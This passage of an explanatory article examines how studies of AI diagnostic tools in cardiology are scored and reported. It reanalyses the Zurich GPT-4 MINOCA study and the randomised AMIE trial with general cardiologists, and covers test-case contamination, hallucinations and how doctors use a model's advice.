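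Private records are safer for testing because a model is less likely to have memorized them. The Minnesota records are not public, and researchers need credentials, training and a signed agreement to use the MIMIC records. HeartAgent scored about the same on the Minnesota records as on the published cases, so there is no obvious sign that memory helped it, but a difference in difficulty between the two sets could hide that effect.

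The MAI-DxO results are more ambiguous. Physicians did better on the emergency cases than on the journal cases (47% against 36%), while MAI-DxO did slightly worse (80% against 83%). This could be because the model remembered some of the journal cases. It could also be because the hospital records left out details the model needed, or because the harder journal cases depended on rare knowledge, which models have in abundance. Using cases published after the model's training ended would be a better test of whether it was remembering them.

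A tool that looks things up during the test might also find the answer that way. HeartAgent can search PubMed, an index of medical papers, and could in principle find the very case it is trying to solve. It also consults a library of 4,000 MIMIC notes with confirmed diagnoses. Zhou and colleagues made sure that no patient appeared in both the library and the test, but the Boston test records came from the same hospital as the library, so the Minnesota score is a better guide to how HeartAgent would do elsewhere.

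### Who decides the correct diagnosis

The best reference diagnosis is based on evidence the model did not have, such as what surgeons found or how the patient did over the following months. Many studies use expert opinion instead, because a patient's final diagnosis doesn't show which other diseases a good doctor would have considered earlier.

For HeartAgent, three experts reviewed each case and wrote down three diagnoses with their reasons. These lists can be debatable. In one published case, a 66-year-old woman had kidney damage, long-standing diabetes and a stiff, failing heart. The experts listed systemic amyloidosis, restrictive cardiomyopathy (a stiff heart muscle that fills poorly) and diabetic kidney disease. Amyloidosis can cause restrictive cardiomyopathy, so two of the three diagnoses could be one disease and its effect on the heart.

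HeartAgent's answer to this case also shows how its four agents work:

- The specialist predictor drafted a list of diagnoses that included amyloidosis and restrictive cardiomyopathy.
- The specialist reviewer proposed more cardiac diseases, including severe aortic stenosis, and recommended dropping heart disease due to high blood pressure.
- The generalist examiner, which looks beyond cardiology, added diabetic kidney disease.
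- The predictor then checked every candidate, removed three and ranked the rest. The experts' three diagnoses took the first three places.
- A reference agent searched textbooks and guidelines for passages that supported each explanation.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the generalist examiner from the version running on the language model Llama-3.3-70B, the score on the Boston records fell from 60% to 53%, a bigger drop than from removing any other part.

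An automated judge compared each of MAI-DxO's answers with the diagnosis in the case report and rated it from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as correct, so an answer did not have to match perfectly. If a heart attack was caused by an aortic dissection, a clinician would want to know whether "heart attack" alone could count as correct, because that answer is close to the truth but could lead to fatal treatment.

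### Turning answers into a score

Rao and colleagues used one of the strictest possible scoring rules. They asked the model to select every correct option and gave full credit only if its answer included all of them and no wrong ones. Medical students compared the model's free-text answers with the answer key.

A model fails a question whether it omits aortic dissection or adds one harmless extra disease, so the reported failure rates do not mean that the models left out the patient's disease in 80% of cases. Suppose a question offers eight possible diseases and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole question right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), a failure rate of 83%.

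The gap in average accuracy was much smaller. After adjusting for other factors, Rao and colleagues found that models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. They conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. That may be true, but an all-or-nothing score cannot show it, because a list that is too long fails just as one that is too short does.

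For their summary measure, they plotted each model's accuracy in five areas on a five-sided chart and took the area of the resulting shape as a share of the maximum. A model with the same accuracy in all five areas scores the square of that accuracy, so 0.81 becomes 0.66 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. This squaring probably explains most of the wider spread between models. The new score ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did.

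Top-k accuracy, a more forgiving rule, measures how often the correct diagnosis appears among the model's first k suggestions. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first suggestion, and top-3 accuracy counts the first three. The score never falls as k increases, so a vendor can raise it by reporting top-10 instead of top-3.

HeartAgent's top-3 scores were 0.56–0.59 on the Minnesota records and 0.56–0.57 on the 30 published cases, depending on which language model it used. Zhou and colleagues define top-3 accuracy in the usual way, but the scores are probably the share of the experts' diagnoses that HeartAgent matched. A score of 0.556 on 30 cases would mean 16.7 correct cases, which is impossible if each case is either right or wrong. However, the experts listed three diagnoses for each case, or 90 in total, and 50 out of 90 rounds to 0.556. Scored this way, a list with the patient's actual disease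 and two alternatives that the experts didn't choose would get 33%, whereas ordinary top-3 accuracy would count it as correct.

The main tests differ in almost every respect:

| Test | Cases | Information | Counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 models at Mass General Brigham | 29 public teaching cases | Revealed in stages | Every correct option and no wrong one | Final diagnosis over 90% right; differential often over 80% wrong |
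| MAI-DxO, hard cases | 304 published cases | A short summary, then whatever the system requested | 4 or 5 out of 5 from an automated judge | 83% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Hospital records | The same | The same | 80% |
| HeartAgent, Minnesota | 300 private records | Clinical notes | Apparently, each match with the experts' three diagnoses | 56–59% |
| HeartAgent, published cases | 30 journal cases | Case text and laboratory results | The same | 56–57% |

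MAI-DxO's score of 83% and HeartAgent's score of 57% do not show which system is better at diagnosing heart disease. MAI-DxO needed one diagnosis that was close enough, while HeartAgent had to match three diagnoses. Most of MAI-DxO's cases were also probably not cardiac. A hospital choosing between two tools should run both on the same patients, with the same information and the same scoring rule.

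Relative percentages can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues report that HeartAgent improved accuracy on the Boston records by more than 36% in relative terms. With Llama-3.3-70B, the score rose from 42% with a simple step-by-step prompt to 60% with HeartAgent, a difference of 18 percentage points.

They also tested HeartAgent as an assistant. Two cardiologists, working together on 100 of the Boston records, had a top-3 score of 65.0% without help, compared with 59.7% for HeartAgent alone. With its help, their top-3 score rose by 12.3 percentage points and their top-1 accuracy by 21.7. The paper's abstract gives the gain in diagnostic accuracy as 26.9%, but in the results that figure is the gain in the quality of the explanations. Results from one pair of doctors can't show how much others would benefit. The randomised trial of AMIE with general cardiologists addresses that question more directly.

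### How an average can hide a complete failure

A Zurich study by Károlyi and colleagues of 156 patients with suspected MINOCA shows why a clinician should look for the counts behind a score. MINOCA is a working diagnosis for people who meet the criteria for a heart attack but have no significantly blocked coronary artery, and it accounts for about 5–10% of apparent heart attacks. Some of these patients lost blood supply to part of the heart, perhaps because of a clot that later dissolved. Others have a disease that resembles a heart attack, such as myocarditis or takotsubo syndrome, a sudden weakening of the heart that often follows severe stress. These conditions need different treatments, and cardiac magnetic resonance imaging (CMR) can often distinguish them.

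The researchers gave GPT-4 the findings section of each CMR report, in German, and asked it to choose one of eight categories. The model received no images, clinical details or impression. Three doctors with different levels of experience did the same task using the same text. The reference was the diagnosis that specialists had made from the full set of images when they wrote the original reports.

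GPT-4 chose the correct category for 67.3% of patients. The most experienced reader scored 80.1%, and the other two scored 68.6% each. The paper also reports accuracy averaged across the eight categories, which was 91.9% for GPT-4.

The paper gives the number of patients in each category and GPT-4's sensitivity for most of them, so a reader can rebuild the counts. The false positives follow from another published figure, the F1 score, which combines correct answers, misses and false positives:

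F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + missed + false positives)

For acute infarction, GPT-4 found 23 of 27 patients and had an F1 score of 59.7%. That works out at 46 / (46 + 4 + 27), so it had 27 false positives. The full reconstruction is:

| Reference diagnosis | Patients | Correct | Missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myocarditis | 41 | 35 | 6 | 14 |
| Pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
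| Takotsubo syndrome | 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Acute or subacute infarction | 27 | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| Ischaemic injury from a clot or a torn coronary artery | 26 | 0 | 26 | 1 |
| No explanation on the scan | 43 | 37 | 6 | 7 |
| Cardiomyopathy | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Systemic or infiltrative disease | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 156 | 105 | 51 | 51 |

The totals agree with the published result of 67.3% (105 out of 156). The total number of misses also equals the total number of false positives, as it must when every patient gets exactly one label.

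GPT-4 identified none of the 26 patients with ischaemic injury, so its sensitivity for this category was zero. The paper's table shows a dash instead, which according to the note means that the researchers could not calculate the value because there were no cases or no predictions. Károlyi and colleagues attribute the missing values to rare categories, but ischaemic injury accounted for 17% of the patients in this study, almost as large a share as acute infarction.

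The average hides this failure because it treats each case as eight yes-or-no questions, one per diagnosis. When GPT-4 diagnosed infarction in a patient with ischaemic injury, it was wrong on those two questions but right on the other six, for not diagnosing myocarditis, takotsubo syndrome and so on. Its 51 errors therefore produced 102 wrong answers out of 1,248 (156 patients times eight categories). That gives an average accuracy of 91.8%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

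A program that always answered "no explanation on the scan" would be right for 43 patients (28%), but its average accuracy would be 82%.

The reconstruction also points to a probable error in the averages reported for the two less experienced readers, 92.2% and 82.0%. These should be equal because the two readers had the same exact accuracy.

GPT-4 wrongly diagnosed acute infarction in 27 patients, who probably included most of those with ischaemic injury. At least six of the 27 must have had ischaemic injury, because GPT-4 misclassified only 21 patients from the remaining categories. The true number is probably much higher, since the two conditions look alike in a report. Both involve damage from a loss of blood supply, and Károlyi and colleagues note that CMR cannot show whether a clot or a tear in a coronary artery caused it.

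If most of these patients did get the infarction label, GPT-4's score of zero out of 26 is less alarming than it seems. The doctor would still know that the heart had lost blood supply, though not that the cause might be unusual. A label of myocarditis would be worse, because it would direct the doctor away from the arteries. Merging the two ischaemic categories would raise GPT-4's exact accuracy to between 72% and 85%, depending on how many patients it had put in the wrong one of the two. The paper would need to publish the full table of reference diagnoses against GPT-4's answers to settle this.

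The human readers also struggled with this category. The most experienced reader identified 12 of the 26 patients. The table gives 77.0% for the intermediate reader, but only 7.7% (two patients) fits the other figures in that row. The reports may not have contained enough information to make the distinction.

GPT-4 agreed with the reference slightly more closely than the expert did on another statistic in the paper, the intraclass correlation (0.84 compared with 0.82). This measure is meant for quantities such as blood pressure. If the researchers applied it to the category numbers, confusing acute infarction (category 4) with ischaemic injury (category 5) would count as a small error because the numbers are adjacent.

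The mix of patients also matters in this study, which combined 50 consecutive patients from a research project with 106 from routine care. GPT-4's average accuracy was 94.1% in the research group and 90.9% in the routine one. Those averages imply a wider gap in exact accuracy, about 76% compared with 63%. Ischaemic injury was much more common in routine care (21% of patients, compared with 8%), and GPT-4 missed it every time. Without those patients, its exact accuracy would have been about 83% in the research group and 80% in the routine one, so the case mix accounts for most of the gap.

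Károlyi and colleagues tested an older model with a simple prompt that they deliberately did not improve, and recorded only its first answer. A current model given clear definitions of the two ischaemic categories might do much better, so the score of zero should not be used to judge current models. Average scores can still be misleading for any model.

### Dangerous diseases and false alarms

Overall accuracy is nearly useless for a disease as rare as acute aortic syndrome, because a model that never mentioned it would be right about it 99.9% of the time. A study should report sensitivity separately for each disease that is dangerous to miss. It should also state how high on the model's list the disease had to appear to count as detected, because a doctor may not act on the ninth suggestion.

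Proving that a model rarely misses a disease takes a surprisingly large number of patients. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n patients with the disease is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that misses 1% of patients with a disease has about a 5% chance of missing none in a sample of 299. A study needs about 300 patients with the disease to exclude a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence if the model misses none of them, and about 473 if it misses one. When a study finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of patients, so a perfect score on 30 dissections is compatible with missing one in ten.

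In the Zurich study, GPT-4 missed all 26 patients with ischaemic injury. By the same arithmetic, its true sensitivity on similar reports was unlikely to be above 11%.

If one in 980 visits for chest pain is a case of aortic syndrome, collecting 300 cases would take about 294,000 consecutive visits. A practical alternative is to measure sensitivity on confirmed cases from many hospitals and false alarms on a separate sample of consecutive patients. However, confirmed cases leave out patients whose aortic syndrome nobody diagnosed, and they may be the ones a doctor most needs help with.

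In peripartum cardiomyopathy, the heart muscle weakens in the last month of pregnancy or the months after birth. It affects about one in 1,000 to 1,500 births in Germany, and doctors may mistake its symptoms for those of a more common condition. In *High sensitivity for peripartum cardiomyopathy among large language models during differential diagnosis*, Gausepohl, Ricke-Hoch and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a fictional 34-year-old woman in an emergency department with breathlessness, swelling, palpitations or some combination of these. They tried all seven possibilities, with and without the information that she had given birth two weeks earlier, so each model received 14 prompts.

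GPT-5 and Claude listed peripartum cardiomyopathy every time. Gemini listed it whenever the prompt mentioned the birth, but left it out in several cases where the prompt did not. Gausepohl and colleagues call this a kind of tunnel vision, in which the model favours common diseases over rare but serious ones.

Every prompt counted as a case of the disease, so a program that listed it for every woman aged 34 would get a perfect score. It is also unclear whether Gemini was wrong. Most women of that age with palpitations and no recent pregnancy do not have this disease, and a doctor who heard only about the palpitations might reasonably think of an abnormal rhythm first.

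A better test would add women of the same age whose symptoms had other causes, such as anaemia, an overactive thyroid or a panic attack, and some who had recently given birth and had only normal swelling. The researchers could then count how often each model suggested the disease unnecessarily. They would also need to repeat each prompt, because they used each one only once.

Such false alarms matter more when the disease is rare. GPT-4's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 78% in the myocarditis study would give these results for 1,000 patients:

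| | Half the patients have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | 450 | 45 |
| False positives | 110 | 209 |
| Missed patients | 50 | 5 |
| Correct negatives | 390 | 741 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 18% |
| Negative predictive value | 89% | 99% |

Researchers often test a model on equal numbers of patients with and without a disease because this makes a small study more efficient. But it also makes the model's positive answers look far more reliable than they would be in a clinic where the disease is uncommon.

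### Whether a stated probability is right

A clinician deciding whether to delay heart attack treatment for a CT scan needs to know how likely aortic dissection is. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its diagnoses are correct. To check this, researchers group its answers by stated probability and compare each group with the reference diagnoses. If a model gives dissection a probability of 80% in each of 200 patients but only 120 (60%) have it, the model is overconfident.

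Researchers can't run this check if they collect only labels. Károlyi and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4 for a category but not a probability, so their study can't show whether the model was less certain about the patients it got wrong.

A useful model must be well calibrated, and it must also give higher probabilities to patients who have the disease than to those who do not. A model that gave every patient with chest pain a one-in-980 chance of acute aortic syndrome would be almost perfectly calibrated in an average emergency department, but it would not help anyone decide whom to scan.

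Calibration can also fail when a tool moves to a new hospital. Suppose a model learned to give certain patients an 80% probability of disease from a set of cases in which half the patients had it. That probability would be far too high at a hospital where only 5% of patients have the disease, even if the model still distinguished sick patients from healthy ones just as well. A hospital should therefore compare a tool's stated probabilities with the final diagnoses of its own patients.

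## The randomised trial of AMIE with general cardiologists

A model can do well on its own and still not improve a doctor's decisions, because the doctor may ignore its good suggestions or accept its bad ones. Comparing doctors who have the model with doctors who don't can show whether it helps. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, using AMIE, a medical research system from Google, and nine general cardiologists at Stanford University.

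The cases were 107 consecutive past patients of Stanford's centre for inherited heart disease. Most had a suspected or confirmed cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle that can run in families. In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, for example, the muscle thickens and the patient may die suddenly at a young age. An implanted defibrillator can prevent many of these deaths, and relatives may need testing. A management plan that omits either can do serious harm even if the diagnosis is right.

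Two cardiologists assessed each case, one of whom was randomly assigned to use AMIE. Both had the text reports and the raw tests, including the ECG traces, echocardiograms and CMR images, but not the genetic results, a full history or a physical examination. The cardiologist without AMIE could use ordinary references such as UpToDate but no language model, according to the registry entry at ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Large Language Models To Improve the Quality of Care of Cardiology Patients*.

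Both cardiologists filled in the same form, with questions on whether the patient had a genetic heart disease, whether to refer the patient to a specialist centre, the most likely diagnosis, what else to ask or test, and how to manage the patient. One of three subspecialists then compared the two forms without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. The subspecialist chose the better answer or declared a tie, and checked each answer separately for errors, omissions and unnecessary content.

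The expert judges did not score the answers against a reference diagnosis, so the trial shows which answers they preferred and where they saw mistakes, but not how often either group named the right disease.

### How AMIE prepared its assessment

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, with no extra training for cardiology. The supplement to *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes four steps:

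1. AMIE drafted an assessment, using four example cases that a subspecialist had already completed.
2. It wrote search queries, ran them on the web and summarised the results.
3. It listed the strengths and weaknesses of its draft in light of those results.
4. It revised the draft.

The researchers chose this method by trying several on five other patients and asking a subspecialist which answers were best. None of these nine patients was in the trial.

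The cardiologist could read AMIE's finished assessment and then ask AMIE questions about it in a chat. AMIE received only the text reports. The cardiologists, who also had the images, noted a clinically important finding missing from the text in 17 of 214 assessments (7.9%).

In one published chat, a cardiologist asked why the patient's weak heart muscle could not be due to poor blood supply. AMIE's first reason was that the history did not mention typical chest pain on exertion. But the trial gave AMIE test reports and no proper history, so the missing mention of chest pain was little evidence that the patient had none. Later in the chat, AMIE listed extended ECG monitoring as a high priority, although it had already quoted results from a monitoring patch.

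### What the judges found

The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AMIE had no effect.

| Subspecialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the whole answer | 50 (46.7%) | 35 (32.7%) | 0.02 |
| Preferred the management plan | 49 (45.8%) | 32 (29.9%) | 0.008 |
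| Preferred the choice of further tests | 47 (43.9%) | 33 (30.8%) | 0.03 |
| Found a clinically significant error | 14 (13.1%) | 26 (24.3%) | 0.033 |
| Found important content missing | 19 (17.8%) | 40 (37.4%) | 0.0021 |

The judges had no clear preference on the diagnosis itself, whether to refer the patient, whether the disease was genetic or what else to ask. The gains were in management, further tests and completeness. This matters for anyone who wants a tool for differential diagnosis, because the headline result is about the answer as a whole.

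O'Sullivan and colleagues treat the two groups as equivalent on diagnosis and referral and write that the general cardiologists were already good at both. That may be true, but 107 cases are too few to establish equivalence, and the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

The judges' comments help explain the pattern. They complained ten times about missing genetic tests or family screening in the answers written without AMIE, and five times in those written with it. Complaints about a missed or wrong diagnosis were closer, at seven without AMIE and five with it. A cardiologist who sees few of these patients may recognise the disease but forget to have the patient's relatives screened, and a long checklist helps prevent that.

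Some judges disliked this thoroughness. One called an assisted answer "quite the info dump", and others objected to speculation about rare diseases. Each group received 17 complaints about unnecessary content, and the difference in the judges' yes-or-no ratings was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that AMIE reduced erroneous extra content, but its results do not support this.

(Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted and counted these comments. A subspecialist also summarised the feedback, but the exact counts deserve some caution.)

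### Rechecking the preference result

The published p-value of 0.02 for overall preference comes from a two-proportion test, which is meant for two separate groups, such as 107 patients who took a drug and 107 who took a placebo. In this trial, each of the 107 cases received one verdict, so a vote for one answer was a vote lost by the other. Treating these verdicts as two independent sets of 107 makes the gap look more certain than it is.

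A sign test suits this design better. It sets aside the 22 ties and asks how often 85 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 35:

p = 2 × P(50 or more heads in 85 tosses) ≈ 0.13

This calculation comes from this reference, not the paper. The same test gives p-values of about 0.08 for management and 0.15 for further tests, so none of the three preferences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The gap in overall preference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +31.

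The published p-values also appear to be one-sided, meaning that they count only results in AMIE's favour. For overall preference, the researchers' own test gives 0.036 when two-sided and 0.018 when one-sided, and the latter rounds to the published value. The p-value for management also fits the one-sided version, but the one for further tests fits neither exactly. A one-sided sign test would still give 0.06 for overall preference.

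None of this shows that AMIE didn't help. The sign test would have given a significant result if the judges had preferred the assisted answer in three of the 35 cases where they preferred the unassisted one. The best estimate is still that they would prefer the assisted answer more often, but the trial was too small to be confident of this. In the trial's *Reporting Summary*, Tu and Ashley explain that the cost and availability of cardiologists largely determined the sample size.

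The results for errors and omissions are more reliable because the researchers used a paired test for these, which counts only the cases where one answer had the problem and the other did not. The paper doesn't give those counts, but judging by its p-value for errors, only the unassisted answer had a significant error in roughly 19 to 22 cases, and only the assisted answer did in 7 to 10. If so, some cases came out better with AMIE's help and a smaller number came out worse.

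There is also reason to be cautious about these results because the judges answered about a dozen questions per case, and testing more questions makes it more likely that one gives a low p-value by chance. The result for omissions would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for twelve comparisons (0.0021 × 12 = 0.025), but the result for errors would not.

The registry also doesn't list errors or omissions as outcomes. The copy of the entry at Syfrah (2025) gives the judges' preference as the primary outcome and the cardiologists' views of AMIE as the only secondary one. The researchers had used nearly the same questions about errors and omissions in an earlier study, so they clearly did not invent them after seeing the trial's results. However, the judges' preference, which they named as an outcome in advance, is the result that weakens under a paired test.

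### Nine cardiologists

The trial had 107 patients but only nine cardiologists, who each completed between 10 and 38 assessments. The fractions in the supplement imply that every cardiologist did half of their assessments with AMIE and half without. This is a strength because a careless cardiologist would lower both groups' results equally.

Even with this balance, cardiologists may differ in how much they gain from AMIE, and 19 assisted cases from one cardiologist are much better evidence about that cardiologist than about others. Both the sign test and the paper's tests treat every case as independent, so all of these p-values are probably somewhat too low as a guide to what other cardiologists would do.

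*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a crossover study of 101 generalist physicians, accounted for differences between physicians and between cases better than the AMIE trial did. Its statistical model included a separate term for each physician and each case, and it had over eleven times as many physicians from which to estimate how much physicians differ.

Switching between cases with and without AMIE could also have hidden some of its benefit. A cardiologist who had just seen AMIE recommend family screening in several cases might remember to add it in the next case without AMIE.

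The supplement gives each cardiologist's answers to a questionnaire about AMIE, and two of them had almost opposite experiences:

| | C7 | C9 | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted cases | 14 | 10 | 83 |
| AMIE definitely or probably helped | 14 | 1 | 46 |
| Saved more than half the time | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Caused a delay of more than 10% | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Clinically significant hallucination | 0 | 3 | 4 |

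Overall, the cardiologists reported that AMIE helped in 57% of cases and saved at least 10% of their time in 50.5%. But C7 alone supplied 13 of the 25 reports of saving more than half the time. These estimates are also weaker evidence of speed than measured times would have been, because the cardiologists knew they were using AMIE and, having not done the same case without it, had to imagine how long it would have taken.

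The table doesn't show whether C7's answers were better than C9's. The supplement gives the questionnaire results for each cardiologist but not the judges' verdicts on each one, so a reader can't tell whether the improvement was widespread or came mainly from two or three people.

### Hallucinations and missing dates

The cardiologists reported at least one hallucination in nine of the 107 assisted cases (8.4%), and in seven (6.5%) they considered it clinically significant. AMIE described excess muscular ridges in a left ventricle when the cardiac MRI report mentioned none. It also confused measurements of the aorta taken at rest with those taken during exercise, and assumed patients' sex without being told.

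The 6.5% rate includes only significant hallucinations that the cardiologists noticed. A cardiologist who believes an invented finding won't report it, so the true rate could be higher by an unknown amount. If they noticed half of the significant hallucinations, about 13% of the cases would have contained one.

C9 reported three across 10 cases, and the other eight cardiologists reported four across 97. C9 may have had unusually difficult cases or checked more carefully, which would also explain the delays. C7, who saved much time, reported none. With so few cases, chance could account for much of the difference, but the difference is still a good reason not to treat 6.5% as a property of AMIE alone.

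O'Sullivan and colleagues write that, with cardiologists overseeing the model, "hallucinations are most often identified". The questionnaire can't establish that, because it records only the hallucinations that somebody identified. To measure the share that cardiologists miss, an independent expert would have to check every AMIE assessment against the source reports and then see which false statements the cardiologist had caught.

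The judges found errors that a cardiologist had not caught. One assisted answer mentioned an obstruction to blood flow out of the heart in a patient who had none, and recommended mavacamten, a drug for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy with that kind of obstruction. Another gave the wrong age. The trial didn't determine whether AMIE or the cardiologist introduced each error.

AMIE often corrected itself when challenged. For example, it withdrew its invented finding of muscular ridges after the cardiologist asked about it. This helps only doctors who already suspect an error. Other comments, however, described AMIE as dogmatic and resistant to alternatives. Its chat instructions, which were to exhibit "the expertise of a highly experienced subspecialty cardiologist", may have contributed to this.

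AMIE made a more instructive mistake because it had not been given the dates of a patient's tests. The patient's CMR scan and echocardiogram gave different ejection fractions, and AMIE attributed the difference to an error in one of the measurements. The cardiologists checked the chart and found that the patient had received a treatment between the two tests and the heart's function had changed, so both measurements were right.

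A doctor who accepted AMIE's explanation might have repeated a scan needlessly, or failed to see that the heart had responded to treatment. The supplement mentions that AMIE similarly combined results from before and after a heart transplant into a single diagnosis. This kind of failure is one of the easier ones to prevent, because a hospital can check whether its tool receives the date of every test and can try the tool on patients whose condition has changed.

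### The 2024 study that came first

The same group had already tested an earlier version of AMIE. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, gave 204 cases from the Stanford centre to three general cardiologists from elsewhere. Each cardiologist first assessed the cases alone and then, after a two-month break, saw their own answers alongside AMIE's and could revise them.

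They changed 195 of the 204 answers. Blinded subspecialists preferred the revised answer in 63.7% of cases and the original in 3.4%, a far bigger gap than in the trial. The design made a big gap likely, because a cardiologist revising an answer can keep everything good in it and add whatever AMIE suggested. A second look might also improve an answer without AMIE, and the study didn't test this, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from AMIE. The randomised trial can isolate AMIE's effect because neither cardiologist had an earlier answer to revise.

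The earlier study did include one comparison that the trial lacks, between AMIE on its own and the cardiologists on their own:

| Subspecialists' finding, 2024 | AMIE alone | Cardiologist alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant error | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Unnecessary content | 29.4% | 15.2% |
| Important content missing | 16.7% | 21.6% |

The difference in missing content could be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear. About 65% of AMIE's errors involved unnecessary care, mostly extra non-invasive tests, while 92% of the cardiologists' errors were omissions. The authors compare using AMIE with a cardiologist to a sensitive test followed by a specific one, because AMIE suggests too much and the cardiologist cuts it down. The idea is appealing and fits the fall in omissions in the later trial, but it works only if the cardiologist removes the unnecessary suggestions.

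Cardiologists working alone made significant errors in 10.8% of cases in the 2024 study and 24.3% in the trial, even though those in the trial also had the images. Different cardiologists, different judges or stricter marking could explain the difference. The error rate with AMIE was 13.1%, which is lower than the unassisted rate in the same trial but no better than the unassisted rate two years earlier.

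The trial's 107 patients were probably among the original 204, which would mean the trial is not an independent test on new patients either. Both papers link to the same public dataset, and both groups had a median age of 59, an age range of 18 to 96, and nearly the same mix of diseases.

That dataset was already public in December 2024, a month before the trial began, when *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024) described the earlier study. AMIE could search the web, so it could in principle have found the cases. There is no sign that it did, and the example queries in the supplement are general questions about genes and genetic testing.

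### Reasons for the design

O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge most of the trial's limits, several of which were deliberate. They used past cases because they did not consider language models safe enough for live patients. No one's treatment changed, so the trial cannot show whether anyone would have lived longer or avoided a needless procedure.

The trial used patients whom other doctors had already referred, to test whether a general cardiologist could manage the kind of case that usually goes to a specialist. That choice suits the question, but it makes the results a poor guide to an ordinary clinic, where fewer patients have an inherited disease and most have had fewer tests. At least 36% of the trial's patients carried a genetic variant that causes or probably causes disease, so a larger share of AMIE's suggestions of genetic disease would probably be false alarms in an ordinary clinic.

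The cardiologists necessarily knew when they had AMIE. The researchers argue that blinding the judges protected the main result. Blinding did protect the marking, but cardiologists might still have worked less hard on cases they were assigned to answer without AMIE. A long and very thorough answer could also have revealed to the judge which cardiologist had used AMIE.

The judges worked at the centre that helped develop AMIE's prompts, though they were not the people who helped. They may share local habits, such as ordering genetic tests early, that AMIE had learned from its four example cases. Only one judge assessed each pair, so the trial couldn't measure how often judges agreed. Having at least two judges for each case, drawn from several other hospitals, would have better tested whether the answers were good by standards other than Stanford's.

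### Discussion and later trials

Published discussion of the trial has mostly taken its figures at face value. In *Co-pilot, Not Autopilot* (2026), Desroche, Cook and Modine call it one of the few controlled results in cardiology and repeat the preference and error rates without questioning the statistics. They also state that the same cardiologists managed each case twice, once alone and once with the model. This was true of the 2024 study, but in the trial different cardiologists managed each case with and without the model.

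The trial tested AMIE only as an assistant, as Desroche and colleagues point out. They want a larger trial at several hospitals, with a model helping doctors prepare for real procedures and for the meetings where heart specialists choose a treatment. They wrote that nobody had run such a randomised trial in interventional cardiology, which treats the heart through catheters, as of July 2026.

Researchers presented two further cardiology studies at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026. One, from Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London, was a pilot in which AI helped consultants answer other doctors' questions. According to its title, *AI-assisted advice and guidance reduces cardiology consultant response time and variability*, replies became faster and more consistent, but that doesn't mean they were better.

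The other was a randomised crossover trial called SCOUT, which a speaker from Fuwai Hospital in Beijing presented as *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs to preserve diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Reviewing only half is much bolder than the approach in the AMIE trial, where cardiologists were supposed to check everything. Its safety depends on how the researchers chose which half went unreviewed, and on whether a few dangerous mistakes got through while average accuracy stayed the same.

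## When doctors diagnose better with a model and when they do not

The AMIE trial had no group in which the model answered alone, so it can't show how much of the information AMIE could provide reached the cardiologists' answers. Trials in other specialties have included such a group, and in several of them doctors who used a model scored well below the model alone.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic scores, a result that later trials tried to explain. Late in 2023, 50 American physicians in general specialties spent an hour on up to six written patient cases (vignettes). All of them could use ordinary references such as UpToDate and Google, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment,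 access to GPT-4 raised scores by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and, after adjustment, scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this result's interval excludes a large improvement but not a modest one. The 16-point advantage is also imprecise (2 to 30 points), because it comes from only three runs through six cases. GPT-4 also had expert help, since the researchers refined a prompt for it and gave it every case in full with all the questions, whereas the physicians got a chatbot and no instructions.

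GPT-4's 92% is its score on a 19-point form, not the share of cases in which it named the right disease. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) later reused the same cases and form. The scoring rules imply that 3 points are for naming plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings for and against each one, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps. A model that fills in every box can do very well on the 12 points for findings, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out findings that seem too obvious to write down.

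### How correct advice gets lost

The accuracy of a doctor who answers first and then sees a model's advice depends on how often the advice changes the answer:

Accuracy with advice = right at first × (1 − spoiled) + wrong at first × corrected

"Spoiled" is the share of right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones, and "corrected" is the share of wrong answers that the doctor changes to right ones. The formula doesn't include the model's solo score. A more accurate model can help the doctor correct more answers, but only if the doctor accepts its suggestions.

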